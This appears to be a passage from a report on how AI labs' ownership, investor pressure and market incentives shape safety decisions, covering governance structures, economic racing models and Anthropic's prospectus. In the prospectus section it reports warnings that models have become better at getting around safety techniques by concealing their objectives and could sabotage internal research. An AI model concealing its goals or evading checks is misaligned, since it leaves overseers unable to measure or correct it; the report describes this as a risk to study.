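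OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring, because they supervise charities and the nonprofit was giving up part of its claim on the business. It made several promises to get their agreement. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

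This lets OpenAI's committee stop a model directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only choose some of the people who could. But the committee is less independent of the company. When the restructuring took effect, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board, whose meetings he observed. The foundation's directors were therefore mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI promised to add a second director without a company seat within a year, but the two boards would still have most of their directors in common.

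Microsoft has no right to appoint an OpenAI director, and most of its power comes from its contracts. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit board could declare that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so OpenAI's largest backer would have had no access to any such systems. Since October 2025 an independent panel has had to verify any declaration, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 even if AGI comes first. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

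Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI was allowed to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft can now do less to restrict OpenAI's business than it could in 2023, but it keeps access to the technology. The safety committee's authority covers only OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, so the committee has no authority over products that Microsoft builds under the licence.

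### Google DeepMind's parent

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, so it can direct the lab without a special share class. It can replace DeepMind's managers, move its researchers to other work or set a release date, and no outside trustee or foundation can block these decisions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, possibly one resembling a nonprofit, but that Google ended the talks without granting it. The internal councils that review DeepMind's models for safety exist because Google's executives want them, and they could dissolve the councils.

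Alphabet's outside shareholders have little control either. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which give them a narrow majority of the votes. Their extra votes protect DeepMind from impatient investors in much the same way as founders' extra votes protect Anthropic. But Alphabet's founders preside over a large advertising and cloud business, and DeepMind's safety decisions are a small part of what they and their managers have to weigh.

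### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get.

Suppose Anthropic's board is considering a two-month delay to make a model safer, at a cost of $3 billion in lost sales. The directors of an ordinary company could approve the delay, but they would normally justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests, perhaps by arguing that an accident would cost more. Anthropic's directors can approve it simply because it protects the public, but they can also refuse it. Delaware law treats their decision on how to balance shareholders' interests against the public's as proper if they were informed, had no conflicting interest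 and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that considered the danger and released the model on time would usually meet that standard, so the law seldom obliges directors to spend on safety.

People affected by the company cannot sue to enforce the balance, because the law says directors owe them no duty merely because the company affects them. Only shareholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the shares in a private company, or the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth in a listed one. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% would have cost about $19 billion. After the listing, anyone with about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price of $83, could bring a case, including a safety charity with a modest endowment.

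The lower threshold for suing equally helps investors who think the company spends too much on safety and those who think it spends too little. It also covers holders of non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google could sue. Either kind of investor would find it hard to win, because courts defer to directors on how to balance profit against public benefit and have decided hardly any cases about it. Anthropic will be a far larger test for the courts than any they have had before. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that it would become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

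The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. Anthropic (2026) has promised to report every year, and its first *Public Benefit Report* closes with a commentary from the trust. A critical commentary could embarrass the board, but the board would not be obliged to act on it.

OpenAI Group has the same general duty, but its promise to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions is much stricter. Two public officials can hold the company to that promise, though they may lack the technical staff to know when the company has broken it. On paper, the promise is the strongest legal protection for safety at any of the three labs, and it came from negotiations with regulators rather than from the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

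### Influence without votes

A shareholder with enough votes can make a decision, while a supplier or customer with bargaining power can only put pressure on those who make it, though that may be enough to change the outcome. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

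The most obvious source of backers' power over safety decisions is control of the computing supply. Amazon and Google must deliver the computing they have promised, but they decide who gets the next batch of scarce chips. A lab that expects to need more capacity in 2028 has reason to stay on good terms with them now, even if its current contracts run into the 2030s. A supplier can also put pressure on a lab at renewal by raising the price or shortening the notice period, without mentioning safety.

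Existing contracts also give suppliers some power, for instance through the conditions on promised financing. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. No known clause lets an investor demand a release or veto a delay. But the published contracts have many redacted passages, and an investor could apply this kind of pressure in an unrecorded conversation.

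A lab that needs another funding round has to anticipate what investors will want. If it expects to raise money in March, it may prefer to release a new model in February. Anthropic's listing has eased this pressure, because the company kept about $117 billion from its share sales. Google and the chip company AMD had also promised to buy $12.5 billion of shares if Anthropic met certain conditions, but they paid at once and dropped the conditions. OpenAI is more exposed, since most of Amazon's promised investment still depends on a listing or on technical progress.

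Anthropic also depends on cloud providers for sales, since their marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue. PitchBook (2026) warned that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment after the listing, this would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its appeal to shareholders. A cloud provider could use this dependence to ask for stronger safeguards, because it does not want its business customers to buy a model that leaks their data. It could also ask for fewer refusals if customers complained that the model was overcautious.

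Employees' wealth in shares may matter more than any of these, because employees make the safety decisions. On 27 November, eight days after trading began, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, exercised options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold the same number for about $75 million. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure that company officers must file after such trades, lists another 11.1 million options. At $90 a share these were worth nearly $1 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce their value by about $100 million. Such packages are normal for early executives of a successful company, but they give the people who run a lab a strong personal interest in what its shareholders think.

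The timing of share sales can strengthen that interest. According to Bercea, current and former staff and non-founder executives could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. More shares become free to sell after the company reports its financial results, and most of the founders' shares do so by November 2027 at the latest. Announcing a long safety pause during those months could cost thousands of employees money just as they were planning to sell. But staff who have already sold enough to be financially secure may find it easier to object or resign.

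### Protection for safety, or for the founders

One argument for these structures is that no group of outside shareholders can dismiss Dario Amodei for delaying a model, and no rival can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside pressure. Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the new arrangement. Investors who bought in November knew the terms, so they have little basis for claiming that the founders took away their rights. The trust's directors are chosen by people who own no shares in the company, which is unusual in a company of any size.

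But the same votes can also protect founders who want to move faster. Nothing in the terms of the Class F share ties its use to safety. The seven founders could use their majority to support a cautious chief executive or to keep a reckless one. They also have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the pledged donations. Special voting shares are also common among companies with no safety mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

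Anthropic's trust should in principle answer this objection, but it is better suited to preventing ordinary governance failures than to judging technical risk. Mowshowitz describes it as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers in health, security, economics and physics support that description, though Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety among other fields. An experienced outsider may be able to recognise when managers are hiding bad news but still depend on them to explain whether a test result is alarming.

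On the evidence so far, the structures protect safety decisions well against shareholders' votes, only partly against suppliers' bargaining power, and hardly at all against the founders' mistakes. This will change as the founders leave. Once their special share lapses, public shareholders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four, because its share does not expire. The trustees, who choose their own successors, will then control the board.

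## Economic models: when profit favours safety and when it does not

Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's foundation can choose to spend money on safety, but their companies must earn enough to pay for computing. Economists use simplified models to work out when a company that cared only about profit would still be careful. Such a company has a fairly good reason to prevent failures that its customers notice and suffer from, but a poor reason to prevent rare disasters that would mostly harm other people.

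### Reputation as a guarantee

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how the market for used cars can deteriorate when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers offer the price of an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. A business choosing an AI model has a similar problem. It can test how well the model writes code, but it can hardly check how thoroughly the lab looked for dangerous abilities. If customers cannot recognise a careful lab, they will not pay it more than a careless one.

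Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981, and Carl Shapiro in 1983, explained how repeat business can solve this problem. A firm with a good reputation charges more than good quality costs it to provide. It could raise its profit for a while by secretly cutting quality, but it would lose the premium once customers found out. In a simple version of the argument, the firm stays careful if

q × R / r ≥ S

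where S is what it saves by cutting corners for a year, R is the yearly profit it owes to its reputation, r is the yearly interest rate and q is the chance that customers find out.

Suppose a lab could save $100 million by skipping a year's safety tests, and the interest rate is 10%. If customers were certain to find out within the year, a reputation worth $10 million a year would be enough to keep the lab careful, because losing $10 million every year from then on costs as much as losing $100 million today. If customers had only a 1% chance of finding out, the reputation would have to be worth $1 billion a year. If they would also find out five years later, it would have to be worth about $1.6 billion a year.

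Reputation therefore works best against failures that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to trace, such as a chatbot that leaks a client's files. It works badly against a model that slightly raises the chance of a terrorist attack, because most careless labs would never cause one and investigators might not learn which model the attackers had used. Customers might also blame the whole industry, so a careful lab would lose business along with the careless one.

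Shapiro added that a new firm must first build its reputation by selling good quality before buyers will pay extra for it. Someone has to finance that period, and the later premium is the return on the investment. A lab's backers could profit from its safety reputation in this way, but only if customers pay more for safety, which only surveys and sales data can show.

The argument also assumes that the firm expects to stay in business and values its future income. A lab might risk all its future premiums if it expected one enormous gain from building a dominant AI system first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a good reputation among the advantages of winning such a race. But they warn that competing companies could keep cutting their spending on responsible development until the advantages of winning, including reputation,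 barely outweighed the danger.

### A lab and its business customers

Business customers can do more than choose between labs, because they can add safeguards of their own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency pays for such a mistake through fines or lost business, while the provider bears no direct cost. The companies act in this order:

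1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

A safer model saves the firms money, and the provider can collect a share of that saving as a higher fee, depending on its bargaining power. Because the provider anticipates this when it makes the first decision, it has some reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing directly.

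Each firm, for its part, aims for a total level of safety that Tsoy calls k_m:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the extra cost that accidents add to each unit the firm sells when safety is at its lowest, and A measures how strongly the firm's profit reacts to its unit costs. β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as safety training increases, and λ is the price of one unit of the firm's own training. The firm counts the provider's contribution towards the target and adds whatever is missing. The provider's training is less relevant to any one firm's business, so n units of it contribute only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

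Suppose β = 1, b = 0.1, A = 1,000 and λ = 1. At a total safety level of x, accidents cost each firm 100/x, so one more unit of safety saves each firm about 100/x². This saving equals the unit's price of 1 when x is 10, which matches the formula's target of √100 = 10.

Now suppose there are eight firms, ρ = 0.5 and the provider's training also costs 1 per unit. The provider's n units then contribute √n to each firm's safety. One more unit adds 1/(2√n), and each firm can cut its own training by the same amount, so the eight firms together save 4/√n. The industry gains from more provider training until this saving falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit, at n = 16. But a provider with a bargaining power of 0.5 that charges a flat subscription collects only half the saving, so it stops at n = 4.

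| | Provider maximises its own profit | Provider maximises the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's level, n | 4 | 16 |
| Provider's contribution to each firm | 2 | 4 |
| Training each firm adds | 8 | 6 |
| Total safety at each firm | 10 | 10 |
| Provider's spending | 3 | 15 |
| Eight firms' spending on training | 64 | 48 |
| Industry's spending | 67 | 63 |

(The provider's spending is n − 1 because a level of 1 stands for the untrained model, which costs nothing extra.)

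When the provider does too little safety work, its customers do the rest, so their products are just as safe but the total cost is higher. A lab's weak safety practice could therefore show up in its customers' budgets before it leads to accidents.

The type of fee also matters. A fee per token raises the firm's cost per sale, which reduces what the two sides can share. If the firms' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider's level in the example falls from 4 to 2.7. The per-token version is closer to current practice, since businesses mostly pay frontier labs by the token.

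Total safety can also fall short of the industry's optimum. Suppose the provider has 64 customers in unrelated markets and the other figures stay the same. Its training now helps so many firms that it brings each of them to a safety level of 11.7 by itself. This is above their own target of 10, so they add nothing. The industry as a whole would gain from going up to 14.7, but the provider stops early because it collects only half the benefit. With flat fees, this kind of shortfall occurs only if the provider's training helps enough firms to make a total above k_m worthwhile and its bargaining power is too low for it to collect most of the gain. Real labs sell to many businesses in different trades, so they may resemble this case more than the one with eight travel agencies.

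Competition between the customers has the opposite effect. If one travel agency has a scandal, its rivals pick up some of its bookings, so the industry as a whole loses less than the agency does. If the eight firms and the provider coordinated their safety spending to maximise their joint profit, they would aim for a total of only 5.5, again assuming that the products are moderately close substitutes.

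Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, and his main measure of welfare does not count the harm that accidents do to consumers. When he adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety can rise or fall. It can fall because a safer model lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and higher sales bring more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. In another appendix, he finds that if a law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, nothing changes except the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

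### How a weak rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers the total, although a very strict one could drive firms away from AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less comforting result, using a model in which a developer builds a general AI system and a specialist adapts it for one use. The two agree how to share the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more.

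In their simplest example, the companies share the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 units, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the product becomes slightly less safe, even though it already exceeded that minimum. The developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist does all the work, stops at 0.49 and keeps almost no profit. The developer earns more than before, but it gains only about a third of what the specialist loses, because it costs more for one company to do all the work than for two to share it.

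Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the companies share revenue equally. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked to commit to this much work in advance, but neither could trust the other to do it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

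The two models differ partly because of when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer's model, the developer's share of revenue is fixed before it starts work, so it can leave safety to the specialist without being paid less. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and bargains afterwards, so a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. Many real contracts fall between the two. A business may agree a price for a year, during which the lab could do less safety work without losing income, but when the year ends the business can renegotiate or leave.

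### Harm to people outside the deal

Both models mainly cover the losses of companies that buy or sell AI, but some accidents would mostly harm people who do neither. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost the lab's investors $50 billion and everyone else $500 billion.

| | Loss in an accident | Expected saving from the measure | Saving minus the $2 billion cost |
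|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Society, including investors | $550 billion | $5.5 billion | +$3.5 billion |

Investors who cared only about their returns would reject the measure, although its benefit to society is nearly three times its cost. Even perfect information about the risk would not change their decision.

Investors would gain from the measure if it also gave the lab a safety reputation that led customers to spend more, adding at least $1.5 billion to the lab's profit. But they would gain more from a $200 million advertising campaign that impressed customers just as much. Reputation gives investors a financial reason to prefer real safety practice to advertising only to the extent that customers can tell the two apart.

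Liability is another possible remedy. The measure pays for itself once investors bear at least $200 billion of the loss, so a law that made the lab pay victims $150 billion would be enough. But the lab must be able to pay, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, with insurers enforcing a minimum level of safety. An insurer that covered the full $500 billion could lower its premium by about $5 billion if the lab took the measure, enough to make the measure worthwhile. Such an insurer would be hard to find, since $500 billion is more than any insurer could pay alone.

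Some investors might care about the wider damage for selfish reasons. A large pension fund may own a small part of nearly every listed company. If $200 billion of the outside losses fell on those companies, the measure would save the fund's portfolio more than it cost the lab. A venture fund with all its money in AI would have no such reason to support the measure.

### Races for a single prize

Competition has so far encouraged care, because customers can leave, but it can encourage haste if most of the reward goes to whoever builds a very powerful system first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance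 of disaster.

The teams also have a level of "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind losing. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability, which shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team is now less likely to win.

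With two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each knows the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that openness can help instead. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If each firm sees the other's progress, it can respond as soon as the other speeds up. If firms can hide new abilities until release, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Labs compete through one model after another, so this setup fits their situation better than one in which each makes a single secret choice.

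Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit and that a disaster would end the profits of both. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they slow down to let safety research catch up, even without a law. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. This somewhat supports the hope that labs will restrain themselves when the danger becomes obvious. But the firms consider only their own profits, so they would slow down later than the public would want.

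Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong the pressure to race could be in one scenario. Three labs decide how much of their compute to put into making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

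Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of 8.25%. A rule that bound all three labs equally would lower this hurdle to 0.25%. No lab would lose its place in the race, and the decision would take account of the danger to all of them.

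In this scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan uses the 18 months and the 75% as illustrations; both are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting chance is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The comparison between the cases is more informative than any of the percentages.

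If investors became much less patient and discounted the future at 12% a year instead of 3%, the racing hurdle would rise only from 8.25% to 10.5%, because most of the hurdle comes from the prize. A lab with very patient shareholders would still race. Patience matters more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it can determine whether restraint is possible.

If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If all three labs instead raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip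 companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the pace of development.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among AI firms, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings a powerful AI system sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk that the system causes a disaster, depending on the size of the market. Dividing the same resources among more firms is worse for safety, because a larger share then goes to speed.

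All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory test of how people behave in a simplified race. Participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game have far less to lose than a lab's managers, but the result suggests that a lab that has fallen behind may need closer watching than the leader.

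### Cheap computing as a lever

Cloud providers can influence a race between AI labs through the price of compute, even if they have no vote at a lab. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Cheaper compute lets labs do more of both, so its effect on safety depends on how much harder systems become to make safe as they become more capable.

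Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and that a lab has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. The lab then gets four times as much compute and divides it in the same way. If safety becomes much harder as performance improves (2 on the model's scale), the odds fall to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If safety becomes only a little harder (0.5), the chance rises to 85%. The dividing line in this example is 1. Above 1, the race becomes safer when compute gets more expensive for all labs, and below 1 it becomes safer when compute gets cheaper.

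Large cloud contracts have a similar effect to a low price for computing. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum payments in its contracts, using more computing costs it nothing extra. If safety gets much harder as capability increases, such contracts could make a race more dangerous even if no supplier asks for a faster release.

A computing supplier might want to help the most careful lab by offering it a discount. Jensen and colleagues find that this works if the discount is so large that rivals can no longer compete, because the favoured lab can then concentrate on safety. A moderate discount can backfire, because it keeps the race close and pushes the rivals to cut corners. It helps most reliably if the favoured lab takes safety far more seriously than its rivals and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the lab is only somewhat more careful, helping it often makes the outcome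 less safe, so being more careful than its rivals is a weaker reason to give a lab a discount than it may seem. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. They also note that a lab that valued safety for its own sake might behave differently.

Safety research needs compute that would otherwise go to customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources. In its scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, customers could lower that chance to 51% by giving up about 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the race. Taking compute from capability research becomes the smaller sacrifice once that research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went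 to uses other than serving paying customers, so by this comparison the lab should slow its research before it limits customers' use.

### Would a shared owner slow the race?

An investor with stakes in several rival labs would gain little when one beat another, and would lose all its stakes if a catastrophe hit every lab. It might therefore prefer a slower race. This matters in practice because several of the labs' largest backers own shares in more than one lab.

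The racing models support, in principle, the idea that shared ownership of the labs favours safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, equal stakes in every lab would reduce enmity to zero, and every team would choose full safety. In Gan's model, an owner of all three labs would choose the common rule because it maximises their combined value. Partial ownership would have a smaller effect. If each lab gave a rival's value a tenth of the weight it gave its own, the racing hurdle in Gan's equations would fall from 8.25% to 6.25%. At half the weight, it would fall to 2.25%.

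For ordinary accidents, however, shared ownership can weaken the incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, an accident cost a lab's investors $50 billion. If $30 billion of that loss came from customers moving to a rival, and the same investors owned an equal percentage of the rival, they would lose only $20 billion overall. The $2 billion safety measure would then save them $0.2 billion instead of $0.5 billion. The companies in Tsoy's model also aim for less safety when they maximise their joint profit. A shared owner would thus have more reason to prevent a disaster that ruined every lab, but less to prevent a scandal that moved customers between labs.

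The actual investors are also poorly placed to slow a race between labs. Most have little formal say over the labs they back, and their stakes in rival labs differ in size, so they still gain if the lab in which they hold a larger stake wins. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also sell computing or chips to the competing labs, and a slower race could reduce their sales. Labs that these investors don't back, including Chinese ones, would have no reason to slow down with the others.

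Competition law is a further obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that US authorities could treat an agreement between labs to hold back products as an illegal restriction of output. Fear of an investigation may discourage even useful cooperation, and in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination are legal. An investor that passed requests to slow down from one lab to another could face the same suspicion. Investors would also weigh only their own losses, so even one that owned every lab would accept more danger than the public should.

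### Predictions that evidence can test

The models make different predictions about what labs, customers and investors will do.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Labs work hardest on failures that customers notice quickly and can trace, and lose sales after a visible lapse | Customers stay, and pay as much as before, after a serious and well-known failure |
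| Supply chain | Business customers add more safeguards when a lab provides fewer | Customers spend the same amount whatever the lab does |
| Externality | Labs seldom pay for costly protection of outsiders unless a law, liability or their own values require it | Labs with little interest in safety pay for such protection voluntarily |
| Racing | Labs shorten their tests when a rival pulls ahead, and rivals slow down only a little when one lab pauses | Testing times do not change with rivals' releases |
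| Compute pricing | A large change in the cost of computing changes how safe new models are | Safety stays the same after large new computing deals |
| Shared ownership | Labs with the same large investors race each other less than labs without them | Labs with shared investors race just as hard |

Some of these tests are easier than others because release dates and prices are public, while labs seldom publish how long they tested a model or what they spent on safety. Published research is an imperfect substitute for that information. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that some work is safer to keep private, such as research on defences that attackers could learn to defeat. A lab that publishes little on a subject may therefore be neglecting it or keeping its work private.

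According to the same review, leaders and employees may do more safety research than their company's commercial interests would suggest, and the founders of all three leading labs wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. If such a lab protects outsiders at its own expense, the reason may have nothing to do with profit. The most useful tests of the models are therefore decisions in which a lab's commercial interests changed while its leaders stayed the same.

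## Statements, disclosures and share prices: how investors value safety

Investors can show how much they value a lab's safety through what they say, what they ask the lab to do and what they pay for its shares. Public statements are the easiest to find but the weakest evidence, because an investor loses nothing by praising safety. Share prices involve real money, but they also reflect everything else investors believe about the company.

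### The reasons backers give

Technology firms tend to praise a lab's safety when they have something to sell. When Google expanded its partnership with Anthropic in November 2023, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, said it would bring AI to more people "safely and securely". Zoom bought a stake in Anthropic in May 2023 and planned to use its models in customer-service software. Zoom's product chief, Smita Hashim, said Anthropic's training method suited "safe and responsible integrations". Both firms were trying to win business customers, so a partner with a cautious image helped their sales.

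Microsoft warns shareholders in its annual reports that AI with unintended consequences could damage its brand and lead to legal liability. Many of its AI products run on OpenAI's models, so a mistake at OpenAI could lead to a lawsuit against Microsoft. Such liability may also become harder to insure. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A company without this cover would have to pay for accidents itself.

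Pension and sovereign wealth funds talk more about regulation. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, looks for companies in places where it thinks AI rules create the largest risks and opportunities, according to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, wants companies to be able to explain how the AI systems they use were designed, trained and tested. These funds own shares in many companies that buy AI, and their requests mostly concern those companies rather than the labs.

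Recruitment comes up less often. When the venture fund Spark Capital led Anthropic's funding round in May 2023, its partner Yasmin Razavi praised a technical team "dedicated to building safe and capable AI systems". Researchers who worry about AI may join such a lab for less money, or stay longer, which benefits its investors as long as the researchers believe in the lab.

Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, made the plainest statement about protecting the value of a stake. He warned in October 2026 that a catastrophic safety incident after Anthropic's listing could sharply lower its share price, according to JRJ's *New York City Comptroller Levine writes to Anthropic's chief executive* (2026, in Chinese).

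These statements don't show what the speakers would give up for safety. A backer could be sincere and still prefer an early release once a delay began to cost it money. The contracts are better evidence, and none of their publicly known conditions rewards safety testing. Investors also had other reasons to buy. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over its rivals in June 2026 largely to its early focus on business customers.

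Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the research firm PitchBook gave the company 8.0 for what it called governance optionality. It expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard, depending partly on whether the founders would have special voting rights and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. PitchBook was rating the company's legal structure, so a lab could score well while testing its models badly.

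### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk warnings in the roughly 300-page filing. Most of the warnings cover ordinary matters such as competition, but five bear directly on what a safety reputation is worth.

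Anthropic warned that highly autonomous models could do harm on a large scale without human intervention. It also warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough money to pay after a catastrophic accident. Victims would then bear any losses the company could not pay for.

Anthropic also warned that its safeguards may not keep up with its models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If a model used inside the company behaved against Anthropic's intentions, it could spoil that work or introduce faults into later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".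 This matters to investors because they cannot test a model themselves and so rely on the lab's measurements. A lab that can no longer measure its own safety practice may keep a good reputation without deserving it.

Anthropic also warned that its safety positions could cost it money. Its IPO filing listed possible consequences including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models could also lead customers to delay purchases. A reputation for safety can therefore help the company attract a cautious bank but lose it a government contract. Anthropic did not estimate either effect, and outsiders cannot tell which is larger. It said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy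 and supporting political groups.

Speaking openly about AI's dangers can also create legal risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about these dangers "may be used against us in litigation". If a lab publishes a worrying test result, the lawyers of any future victim can use it to show that the lab knew about the danger. They would not have that evidence if the lab had never run the test.

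### Why risk factors say little about conduct

US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If a prospectus omits or misstates such a risk and the shares then fall, buyers can sue for their losses. An honest mistake is usually no defense for the company. An extra warning adds only a few lines of text and makes a lawsuit harder to win, so lawyers include nearly every risk they can think of.

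Careful and careless companies publish much the same warnings. Suppose one lab tests each new model for three months and another for a week. Lawyers for both would truthfully write that testing may fail to detect dangerous behaviour.

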